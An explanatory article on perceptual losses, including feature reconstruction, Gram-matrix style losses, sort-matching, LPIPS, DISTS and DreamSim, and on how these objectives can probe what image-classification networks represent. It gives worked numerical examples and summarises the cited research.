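# Perceptual losses as objectives for probing neural networks

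## Background: comparing images inside a network

A perceptual loss measures the difference between two images by comparing the activations they produce inside a trained neural network. A simpler measure would compare the images pixel by pixel. Computer vision researchers developed perceptual losses in the mid-2010s for image synthesis, including style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. In 2017, an article on interpreting neural networks proposed also using them as objectives for finding out what a network represents about an image and what it discards.

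Pixel differences are a poor measure of how similar two images look. Shifting an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. A pixel-by-pixel comparison then gives the largest possible difference, although a person sees the same stripes. A loss based on activations can be much smaller if the network responds more to the pattern than to its exact position. Because this loss depends on the network, it isn't a neutral measure of similarity, but it might reveal something about the network itself.

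### Layers, channels and feature maps

A neural network consists of simple numerical operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before it and combines them using adjustable numbers called weights. The activation of a single unit in a layer is the number it outputs for a given input.

Work on perceptual losses usually uses convolutional networks, in which most units take their input from a small patch of the preceding layer. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters, which are small sets of weights, at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter and its map form one channel of the layer. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, describe a layer's feature maps as filtered versions of the input image.

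AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in much of the early research, illustrates the sizes involved. In the version that Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained for *Convergent Learning*, the first convolutional layer has 96 channels, each with a feature map of 55 by 55 positions. This gives 290,400 activations, more than the roughly 155,000 colour values in the input image. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, but each map is only 13 by 13. The three layers after that have no spatial grid, and the last one outputs 1,000 scores, one for each object category. Units in higher layers also depend on larger parts of the image. In an image 227 pixels wide, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a patch 11 pixels across, and a unit in the fifth depends on a patch 163 pixels across.

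A layer's activations for an image can be treated as the coordinates of a point in that layer's activation space. A perceptual loss is the distance between two images' points, or between statistics of their activations. The network that supplies the activations is called the loss network, and its weights stay fixed.

### Changing the image while the weights stay fixed

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the derivative of the network's error, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats.

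The same calculation also gives the derivative with respect to each input pixel, so a researcher can hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the rule for raising a unit's activation. To reduce a loss L instead, the rule becomes x ← x − ε ∂L/∂x, where x is the image and ε is the step size.

For example, suppose a unit receives two pixels, p and q, and outputs 2p − q. Its weights, 2 and −1, stay fixed. The image starts at p = 1 and q = 1, which gives an activation of 1, and the target activation is 3. The loss is the squared error, so it starts at 4, and its derivatives are −8 for p and 4 for q. A gradient descent step of size 0.05 raises p to 1.4 and lowers q to 0.8, which brings the activation to 2 and the loss to 1. Further steps approach p = 1.8 and q = 0.6, where the activation is 3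 and the loss is zero.

The descent can reach other solutions, depending on where it starts. Starting from p = 2 and q = 2, it ends at p = 2.4 and q = 1.8, where the activation is also 3. Moving from the first solution to this one changes the image but not the unit's activation. Such a change to the image is an invariance of the unit, or of a whole layer if none of the layer's activations change.

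Gradient descent on an input also produces adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded on every network and every picture they tried, with changes a person can hardly see. AlexNet labeled all the photographs they altered for it "ostrich". Many of the altered pictures also misled networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

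A robust model is a network trained to withstand small changes to its input that would otherwise cause errors. Each training step searches for the small perturbation of the input that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the perturbed input. Matching activations has a different result in robust models than in standard networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) changed one photograph until its activations in the layer just before the output nearly equalled those of a second photograph. The result still tended to look like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but came to resemble the second when they used a robust model.

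### From feature inversion to the suggestion of 2017

Perceptual losses descend from attempts to reconstruct an image from a network's activations. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) cite a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams as a forerunner. They extended the idea to the large convolutional networks of the day and added a prior, a penalty that keeps the optimised image close to natural images.

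They recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a close copy of AlexNet, then started from random noise and used gradient descent to find an image with nearly the same activations. They did this for 100 photographs at each of 20 successive stages. To measure the error, they divided the remaining distance between the two sets of activations by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20 percent and was 8.5 percent at the final stage.

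Images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph, though increasingly blurred with depth. Those from later layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers showed several copies of the bird, or of parts of it, at different positions and scales. If two different images produce the same activations in a layer, that layer does not encode the differences between them. This inference is only approximate here, because the activations never matched exactly and the prior also affects the reconstructed image. With a much weaker prior, Mahendran and Vedaldi still matched the activations accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

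Within a year, Gatys and colleagues had adapted the procedure to make art. They also started from noise, but matched the content of a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront and the style of a painting at the same time. The content term compares activations position by position, while the style term compares correlations between channels over the whole image. They used VGG, another image classifier, as the loss network. They also reconstructed photographs from single layers and reached much the same conclusion as Mahendran and Vedaldi. Lower layers reproduced the photograph almost perfectly, while higher layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels.

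Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, contrasted "perceptual loss functions" with the per-pixel losses then common in image processing. They used the perceptual loss to train a second network that transforms any photograph in a single pass. Its results looked similar to those of Gatys and colleagues, and it produced them about a thousand times faster. This was a clear gain for making pictures, but for studying the loss network, optimising an image directly has the advantage that the result does not depend on a second network's trained weights.

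The proposal to use these objectives to study networks came from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. Feature visualisation means optimising an image so that a chosen part of a network responds strongly. Most of the images in the article maximise the activation of one channel. The article also says that style-transfer objectives "can teach us about the kinds of style and content a network understands", and that objectives from feature inversion help to show what information a model keeps and what it throws away. It presents both as suggestions for further work, and notes that the field was only beginning to learn which objectives are interesting.

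The suggestion was natural because the techniques already shared a basic method. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later article in the same journal, groups style transfer and feature visualisation with DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates the patterns in an image that already activate a layer. Each technique describes the desired properties of an image in terms of a network's activations, then adjusts the image by gradient descent until it has them.

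"Probing" here means optimising inputs and examining the resulting images. In research on neural networks, a probe is more commonly a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as the position of an object. Training such a classifier fits new weights without changing the input. Li and colleagues use the word in a third sense, to mean training several networks and comparing their units.

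### Why units of different networks do not correspond

A perceptual loss compares two images by their activations in one network. The same formula cannot measure how differently two networks process one image, because it compares activations unit by unit, and the first unit of a layer in one network has no particular relation to the first unit of the same layer in another.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. As Li and colleagues point out, reordering the units, and their outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. The 96 channels in AlexNet's first layer alone can be ordered in about 10^150 ways, all of which give the same outputs.

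For example, networks 1 and 2 are identical except that two units in one layer are swapped, along with their connections. Image A produces the activations (1, 0) in network 1 and (0, 1) in network 2. Image B produces (3, 1) in network 1 and (1, 3) in network 2.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Squared difference between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for image A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
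| Activations for image B | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 8 |
| Squared distance from A to B | 5 | 5 | |

Suppose the next layer of network 1 computes twice the first activation minus the second, which gives 2 for image A and 5 for image B. The weights in network 2 are reordered along with the units, so its outputs are the same. The two networks compute the same function, yet comparing their activations gives differences of 2 for image A and 8 for image B. The distance between the two images' activations is 5 in both networks. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that reordering the units changes neither the distances nor the angles between the activations of different inputs.

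If real networks differed only in the order of their channels, reordering the channels would be enough to make them comparable. Li and colleagues tested this with four AlexNet-type networks trained from different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of the test images correctly. For each channel in one network, they looked for the channel in another whose activations correlated best with it. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had only about 0.3, so some channels had no close counterpart. Channels in the middle layers were even harder to match.

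In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compare networks without searching for counterparts. They measure the similarity between every pair of inputs inside each network, then compare the two sets of similarities. They argue that distances between inputs tend to be alike in networks trained from different starting weights, and cite the success of perceptual losses and style transfer as evidence that such distances are meaningful.

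Distances inside a network still need to be compared with care, because they depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling all the activations in the toy layer and halving the weights that follow would leave the outputs unchanged but raise the squared distance from A to B from 5 to 20. A perceptual loss may therefore be larger in one network than in another only because the first network's activations have a larger scale. Kornblith and colleagues remove this effect by normalising their measure.

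The final outputs of two classifiers can be compared directly because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, the same position stands for the same class in both. Objectives that set two networks against each other can use this correspondence. Pixels also correspond, so a researcher can run the same matching procedure separately in each network, with the same reference image and starting point, and compare the resulting images. Any difference between the images may come from what the networks represent or from how easily gradient descent works in each.

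## Two ways of comparing activations: by position and by overall statistics

A researcher optimising an image to match a reference has to choose how to compare the two images' activations. The feature reconstruction loss compares them position by position. The style loss compares statistics taken over the whole image, so it doesn't depend on where a pattern occurs. Of two candidate images, one can be closer to the reference by the feature reconstruction loss and the other by the style loss.

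### The two formulas

Suppose a layer has C channels, each with a feature map H positions high and W positions wide. Let F(c, p) be the activation of channel c at position p for the image under optimisation, and R(c, p) the same activation for the reference. Johnson and colleagues define the feature reconstruction loss as

Feature loss = (1 / CHW) × Σ [F(c, p) − R(c, p)]²

where the sum runs over all channels and positions. CHW is the number of activations in the layer, so the loss is an average, and a layer with more units does not have a larger loss for that reason alone.

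The style loss starts from the Gram matrix, a table with one row and one column for each channel. The entry for channels c and d is

G(c, d) = (1 / CHW) × Σ F(c, p) F(d, p)

where the sum runs over positions only. The entry is large if both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diagonal entries, where c and d are the same channel, measure how active each channel is overall. The style loss is the squared Frobenius distance between the Gram matrices of the two images, which means subtracting one table from the other, squaring every entry and adding up the squares:

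Style loss = Σ [G(c, d) for the image − G(c, d) for the reference]²

Each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over positions, so rearranging the positions in the same way for every channel leaves the matrix unchanged. Its size depends only on the number of channels, so the style loss can compare images of different sizes, whereas the feature loss needs feature maps of the same size.

The style loss is even more sensitive than the feature loss to the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the feature loss by 4 and the style loss by 16.

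### A case where the losses disagree

A layer with two channels and two positions, left and right, is enough to show how the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose channel 1 responds to vertical edges and channel 2 to horizontal ones. Image A has a vertical edge on the left and a horizontal edge on the right. Image B has these edges swapped. Image C has both edges on the left and nothing on the right.

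| | Channel 1 (left, right) | Channel 2 (left, right) | Feature loss from A | Style loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Image C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The layer has four activations, so CHW is 4. All four activations of B differ from those of A by 1, so the feature loss is 4/4 = 1. Only two activations of C differ from those of A, so its loss is 2/4 = 0.5.

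In image A, the two channels are never active at the same position. After division by 4, its Gram matrix has 0.25 in both diagonal entries and 0 in the other two. Image B has the same matrix. In image C, the channels are active together, so all four entries are 0.25. The matrices of A and C differ by 0.25 in two entries, so the sum of the squared differences is 0.125.

C is closer to A than B is under the feature loss, but B is closer under the style loss. The style loss between A and B is zero, so gradient descent on it would leave B unchanged.

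Moving an edge increases the feature loss twice as much as deleting it, because a moved edge produces an error at both its old and new positions, while a deleted edge produces one only at its old position. The loss is also the same whether a pattern moves or disappears and another appears in the new place.

### Style transfer step by step

Style transfer combines the two losses, using the feature loss as the content term. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) used the 19-layer version of VGG as the loss network. Its 16 convolutional layers form five blocks, and a pooling layer after each block shrinks the feature maps. The name conv4_2 refers to the second convolutional layer of the fourth block.

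They first rescaled the network's weights so that each filter had a mean activation of 1 over images and positions, which does not change the network's output. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small patch, with average pooling, because the resulting images looked slightly better. Average pooling does change what the network computes, so their images reflect a modified VGG rather than the original classifier.

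The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pass the painting through the network and store its Gram matrices at conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1.
2. Pass the photograph through the network and store its activations at conv4_2.
3. Create an image of white noise and pass it through the network.
4. Compute the content loss at conv4_2 and the style loss at the five style layers, each with a weight of 1/5. Multiply the content loss by α and the style loss by β, and add them.
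5. Use backpropagation to find the derivative of this total for every pixel, and update the image.
6. Repeat the last two steps until the image settles.

Gatys and colleagues updated the image using L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the gradients from recent steps to choose the next step. Generating an image of about 512 by 512 pixels could take up to an hour on the hardware of the time.

Their constants differ from those of Johnson and colleagues. The content loss is half the sum of squared differences, without dividing by the size of the layer, and each layer's style loss is a quarter of the value given by the formula above. For image C, this gives a content loss of 1 and a style loss of about 0.031. The ranking of B and C stays the same, but a ratio of α to β is hard to interpret without knowing the constants.

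For most of their paintings, the ratio was between 0.0005 and 0.005. At 0.0001, the result was a textured version of the painting with hardly any trace of the photograph. At 0.1, the photograph was easy to recognise but the style matched less well. Usually no image satisfies both terms perfectly, so a style-transfer result is a compromise that depends partly on the weights.

The choice of content layer also visibly changed the result. With the content term at conv2_2, the painting's texture looked laid over the photograph. At conv4_2, edges and colours changed to fit the painting while the objects remained. The starting image mattered less, though starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise pulled the result slightly towards that image's layout.

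### Training a second network on the same losses

Johnson and colleagues placed their second network, the transformation network, in front of the loss network. The loss network computes the content and style losses for each stylised image that the transformation network produces. Backpropagation carries the derivatives through the loss network to the output image, and from there to the weights of the transformation network, which are the only weights that change.

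Each painting needs its own transformation network, which took about four hours to train on 80,000 photographs. Using 50 new photographs and Picasso's *The Muse*, Johnson and colleagues found that a single pass through the network reached about the same loss as 50 to 100 iterations of direct optimisation. Direct optimisation usually gave satisfactory results within 500 iterations, so it could reduce the loss further. This is another reason to prefer it for studying the loss network.

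Their second task, super-resolution, gives cleaner evidence about the effect of the loss. The goal is to produce a sharp image from a small, blurred one. They trained two networks with the same architecture, data and procedure, one to minimise the pixel difference from the true image and the other to minimise the feature loss at an early layer of VGG. Any systematic difference between the results must therefore come from the loss.

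The network trained on the feature loss produced sharper edges and finer details, such as eyelashes. It also left a faint cross-hatch pattern and scored lower on a standard measure of pixel accuracy. In a picture of a horse and rider, it sharpened the outlines of both but left the trees behind them blurred.

Similarly, in style transfer, people and a cat's face stayed recognisable while the background warped. Johnson and colleagues suggest that VGG has units selective for people and animals because both appear in its training images. They relied on a handful of pictures and did not test the explanation, but their inference is an early example of using a perceptual loss to learn about the loss network.

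### Why the feature loss needs an image prior

Few images closely match a reference image's activations in an early layer, but many more do in a deep layer, and most of those look unnatural. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) faced this problem in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, when they trained a generator network to turn AlexNet's activations back into an image.

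With a pixel loss alone, the generator produced blurred images. Deep activations do not fix the exact position of every detail, so the generator minimises its error by averaging over possible positions. Adding a feature loss, computed at AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, restored details but also filled the images with fine-grained noise. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that many unnatural images produce the same activations as any given natural one. The feature loss does not separate them, so something else is needed to select the natural image.

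Dosovitskiy and Brox learned their image prior through adversarial training instead of designing it by hand, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The adversarial term in their loss is therefore the image prior. They also kept a small pixel loss, which made training more stable but had little effect on the final images.

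The table gives their errors for reconstructions from fc6, AlexNet's first layer without a spatial grid, as percentages of the average distance between two different test images.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation with a hand-made prior (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |
| Generator trained on a pixel loss | 46% | 79% |
| Generator trained on feature, adversarial and pixel losses | 55% | 48% |

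Direct optimisation matches the activations best, so it is better suited to finding out which images a layer fails to distinguish. The generator trained with all three terms gives more natural pictures, but some of their detail may come from its training photographs and not from the layer. When Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the feature loss and kept the adversarial term, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the originals, so a strong prior can evidently add convincing content of its own.

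They also tried other loss networks, including one trained on video without labels and an AlexNet with random weights. Even the random network preserved the main features of the images, although the generator's input activations still came from a trained AlexNet. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the loss network has learned anything useful about images.

### Gram matrices as a comparison of distributions

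Gatys and colleagues chose the Gram matrix because it captures texture. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why the matrix works. It treats each position in a layer as a sample, which is a list of C numbers, one activation per channel. An image is then an unordered collection of samples, and the style loss measures how much two collections differ.

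The proof uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two collections of samples using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are. The squared discrepancy is the average score within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Li and colleagues show that the style loss equals the squared discrepancy, up to a constant, if the kernel is the squared inner product of the two samples.

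Images A and C provide an easy check. The samples of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of C are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The average score is 0.5 within A, 1 within C and 0.5 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With the normalisation of Johnson and colleagues, the constant is the square of the number of channels, here 4, and 0.5/4 gives the style loss of 0.125 in the table. B has the same samples as A in the other order, so the discrepancy between A and B is zero.

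With the squared inner product as the kernel, the style loss can be zero even when the two distributions of activations differ. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) gives an example with one channel. One feature map has an activation of about 0.707 everywhere, and the other is 0 in one half and 1 in the other half. Both have the same Gram matrix, because the matrix depends on the average squared activation, which is 0.5 in each case.

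The average square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the mean and variance can both change while the average square stays the same. Risser and colleagues traced a common fault in synthesised textures, brightness and contrast that drift across the image, to this ambiguity. They also solved the equations numerically for up to 64 channels and always found distributions with different variances but the same Gram matrix. This argument assumes that some image can produce any chosen set of activations, which may not hold for a real network.

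Reversing the sign of every activation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, as Huang and Gupta (2020) point out in *Style is a Distribution of Features*. Each feature map is a list of numbers, one per position, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per position. The Gram matrix consists of the inner products between these points, which stay the same when all the points are rotated or reflected together. Two images have the same Gram matrix exactly when some combination of rotations and reflections turns the activations of one into those of the other. For example, swapping two positions in every channel is a reflection, and turning (0.707, 0.707) into (0, 1) is a rotation by 45 degrees.

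Many networks set negative activations to zero (rectification). Sign reversal is then not a concern, but the example of Risser and colleagues still applies because it has no negative values.

### Means, variances and sorted activations

If style is a distribution of activations, other ways of comparing distributions should work too. Li and colleagues tried several of them in VGG-19. One compares only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. Others replace the squared inner product with a different kernel. Using the plain inner product, for example, amounts to comparing only the channel means.

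All of these statistical comparisons transferred style acceptably, but their results differed more as the weight of the style term increased. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the style of one painting from the upper layers of the same network, the plain inner product gave thick strokes and the squared inner product gave a finer texture.

Two sets of activations can have the same mean and standard deviation but differently shaped distributions. For example, a channel with activations (3, 0, 3) for one image and (1, 4, 1) for another has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 in both cases, but two positions are strongly active in the first image and only one in the second. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) argues that most style losses miss such differences because they match only means, variances and correlations. The loss it proposes also matches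 higher-order statistics, such as skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is.

Sorting compares the whole distribution of a channel. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, use a procedure called sort-matching:

1. Sort the channel's activations for the image under optimisation, and remember where each one came from.
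2. Sort the channel's activations for the reference.
3. Give the smallest activation in the image the smallest reference value as its target, the next smallest the next value, and so on.
4. Measure the distance between the activations and their targets.

In the example, the sorted activations are 0, 3 and 3, and the sorted reference values are 1, 1 and 4. The position with activation 0 gets the target 1, and the two positions with activation 3 get the targets 1 and 4. The mean squared difference is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, so the loss is nonzero even though the two sets have the same mean and variance.

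The two equal activations get different targets. Classical histogram matching, an older technique for adjusting an image's tones, would give them the same target, so it would match the distribution only approximately. Ties like this are common in neural networks because rectification produces many zeros.

Sorting adds little time on a graphics processor. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) reports 2.17 milliseconds per image for a style-transfer network that uses sort-matching and 2.07 for one that matches means and standard deviations. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adopted sort-matching for feature visualisation in *VITAL*.

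Zhang and colleagues sort each channel separately, which loses information about which channels are active together. Huang and Gupta keep this information by comparing the full distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of samples into the other. They train small networks to estimate this distance because the exact calculation is slow.

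The next table shows all of these losses for the earlier images. Image D is image A with every sign reversed, so it can occur only where activations may be negative. The sorted loss is the mean squared difference over all four activations.

| Loss from image A | B (edges swapped) | C (edges together) | D (signs reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gram matrices | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
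| Channel means and standard deviations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sorted activations, channel by channel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance, full distribution | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Sorting is more exact than the Gram matrix within a channel, but it gives C a loss of zero. The loss that Kalischek and colleagues use in practice also gives C a loss of zero, because they compute their higher-order statistics one channel at a time to save computation.

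Combining losses can fill some of these gaps. Risser and colleagues compared several statistics for texture synthesis. Matching each channel's histogram kept the brightness stable but sometimes broke up small structures. Matching the Gram matrix as well gave the best textures.

### What changes with layer depth

The earlier reconstructions showed that matching activations constrains the exact pixels less in deeper layers. The feature loss still compares activations at every position in these layers, but each position summarises a large patch of the image, so small changes within a patch may have little effect on the activations at that position.

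The style loss changes differently with depth, with early layers contributing colours and fine texture and later ones adding larger structures. The Gram matrix also discards less information in later layers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, conv1_1 in VGG-19 has 64 channels and 50,176 positions, or about 3.2 million activations, while its Gram matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. At conv5_1 there are 512 channels and only 196 positions, which gives 100,352 activations. The Gram matrix there has 131,328 distinct entries, more than the number of activations, so many of its entries are redundant.

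In a layer with no spatial grid, each channel has a single activation, and the Gram matrix determines all of them except for an overall sign. If the activations cannot be negative, a style loss of zero therefore means that every activation matches, just as a feature loss of zero does.

Huang and Gupta found a related effect in a layer that still has many positions. When they matched the full distribution of activations in the fifth block of VGG, the result nearly reproduced the global structure of the painting, even though their loss contains no information about position. In style transfer, objects from the painting began to appear in the photograph, and for some pairs of images they had to limit the matching to the first three or four blocks. This is probably because deep units respond to large, overlapping patches, and there may be few other ways to fit the same patches together.

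Style matching in a deep layer can therefore preserve layout even when the optimisation works correctly. "Style" and "content" are names for two calculations, and what each one captures depends on the layer.

### How the choice of loss limits a probe

A probe can only reveal differences that affect its loss. Suppose a researcher matches the style of the same photograph in an early layer of two networks, and both results have a scrambled layout. The researcher can't conclude from this whether either network represents layout, because the style loss allows this scrambling. If one network represented the arrangement of objects much more precisely than the other, the feature loss could reveal the difference even if the style loss didn't.

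The feature loss can hide differences too. Minimizing it at the first layers of most image classifiers produces something close to the original photograph, so two networks may look alike there even if they differ in later layers. Because the loss is sensitive to position, it can also exaggerate the difference between two networks that represent the same patterns when only one of them tolerates small shifts.

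Matching activations position by position tests what a layer discards more directly than matching Gram matrices does. If two images produce the same activations at a layer, later layers cannot respond differently to them unless some information bypasses that layer. Model metamers, which are images optimised to give nearly the same activations as a reference image, rely on this. Two images with the same Gram matrix can still have different activations, so later layers can respond differently to them.

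Style losses are instead suited to studying which textures and combinations of patterns a network represents. For this purpose, the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of layer. A loss that handles each channel separately cannot show whether two networks differ in the patterns they combine, because images like A and C are equally good solutions. Fitting the weights of a perceptual distance to human judgements makes the result depend on people's preferences as well as on the network.

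The same formula may test different things in two networks. Huang and Gupta report that the style transfer of Gatys and colleagues works much worse in a version of VGG with batch normalisation, which shifts each channel's activations to have a mean of zero. They suspect that a major cause is the Gram matrix's insensitivity to sign, because centring makes the activations of the two images more likely to have opposite signs, but they did not test this separately. A researcher who compared the two versions of VGG by their style-transfer results could mistake a weakness of the loss for a difference in what the networks represent. Repeating the comparison with a loss that is sensitive to sign, such as one on channel means and standard deviations, would help to distinguish these explanations.

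## Perceptual distances fitted to human judgements

The losses described so far weight every channel in a layer equally, and they may not match how people judge similarity between images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) measured how well such losses agree with a large set of human judgements, then used the judgements to choose a weight for each channel. They named the resulting distance Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

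### The LPIPS calculation

Like the feature loss, LPIPS compares activations position by position. For two images, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Pass both images through the loss network and record their activations at several layers, for example the five convolutional layers of AlexNet.
2. At each position, treat the activations of all the channels as one list, and divide the list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares).
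3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add the averages from all the layers.

For example, suppose a layer has three channels and two positions. At the first position, the activations are (3, 4, 0) for one image and (3, 0, 4) for the other, and at the second they are the same for both images. Both vectors at the first position have length 5, so normalizing them gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the differences are 0, 0.8 and −0.8. If every weight is 1, the squared differences add up to 1.28, and averaging over the two positions gives 0.64. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the last two differences are halved before squaring, and the layer contributes 0.16.

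The second step scales the activations at each position to unit length, so LPIPS, unlike the feature loss, doesn't depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations. It also discards how strongly the channels respond at each position. Activations of (3, 4, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0) become identical, so a strong pattern and a faint one may have a distance of zero in that layer.

### The judgements behind the weights

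Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgements from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each judgement, a worker saw an image patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and errors made by neural networks. Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would compare low-level details and pay less attention to what the picture showed.

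The channel weights were trained together with a small network that predicted people's choices from the two LPIPS distances, while the loss network stayed frozen. The weights could not be negative, because a larger difference in one channel should never reduce the distance between two images. LPIPS has 1,152 channel weights with AlexNet and 1,472 with VGG.

The weights were fitted on about 300,000 judgements and tested on others, including judgements of images produced by super-resolution, video deblurring, colourisation and frame interpolation algorithms. A distance is scored by the share of people who chose the patch it ranks closer. If four out of five people chose that patch, the distance scores 80 percent. Because people disagree with one another, a person would average only 73.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

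These were the scores in 2018:

| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 63.2% |
| SSIM and FSIM, older hand-designed measures of image similarity | 63.1% and 63.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Network with filters set by clustering, without labels | 66.6% |
| Four self-supervised networks | 67.2–68.4% |
| Three image classifiers | 67.0–68.9% |
| The same classifiers with fitted channel weights (LPIPS) | 69.2–70.0% |

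The self-supervised networks learned from tasks that need no human labels, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of a picture. They agreed with people about as well as the classifiers did. Even the network whose weights were set by clustering beat all the older measures. Most of the improvement over pixel differences therefore came from ordinary training on images, before any fitting to human judgements.

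Fitting the channel weights added 0.9 to 2.2 points. The gain was smaller on the outputs of real algorithms, at 0.3 to 1.5 points, probably because the weights had been fitted to other kinds of distortion. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the entire network on the judgements, but for all three classifiers this scored lower on the real algorithms' outputs than fitting the channel weights alone.

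### DISTS and DreamSim

LPIPS penalises differences in texture that people barely notice. Two photographs of different parts of the same lawn look alike, even though the blades of grass are in different places. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which LPIPS ranks a heavily compressed picture of grass closer to the original than a clean picture of another part of the grass, although people prefer the clean picture.

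Their alternative, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), uses a modified VGG-16 and compares each channel in two ways:

Texture term = 2 m₁m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)

Structure term = 2 c / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the channel's mean activations for the two images, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and c is the covariance between the two feature maps. Small constants, omitted here, prevent division by zero. Both terms equal 1 for identical images. DISTS is one minus a weighted sum of all the terms.

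DISTS combines the two kinds of comparison used in style transfer, since its texture term ignores position and its structure term depends on it. For images A and B in the earlier example, whose edges are swapped, the texture term is 1 in both channels and the structure term is −1. The weights on the two terms determine how much the swap adds to the distance. Ding and colleagues fitted these weights to human ratings of image quality, while also minimising the distance between patches cut from the same texture.

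DISTS also includes the image's own pixels as an extra layer, so that only identical images have a distance of zero. Ding and colleagues demonstrated the effect by starting from noise and minimising each distance to a reference photograph. DISTS recovered the photograph, while LPIPS recovered most of it but left visible artefacts. The pixel layer is useful for measuring image quality, but in a probe it would hide what the network discards, because it penalises changes to the image that leave the network's activations unchanged.

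Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a later version in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*. It first locates the textured regions, then balances the structure and texture terms separately in each part of the image. It needs no human scores for training.

Fu and colleagues introduced DreamSim in 2023 to measure larger differences between images, such as those in layout, pose and content. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) explains that DreamSim combines the outputs of several networks into one list of numbers per image. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks themselves on human judgements of about 20,000 image triplets made with text-to-image generators.

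DreamSim does not compare images position by position, so small shifts have little effect on it. *MS-GS* (2025), a paper on reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, reports that DreamSim barely changed when images moved by a few pixels, while SSIM dropped steeply.

### Use with current image generators

Researchers have used perceptual distances both to train image generators and to evaluate the results. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of both in super-resolution, inpainting, video generation and other tasks. Several recent papers use LPIPS or DreamSim for evaluation. *FreeSliders* (2025), for instance, uses LPIPS to measure how much an edit changes a generated image.

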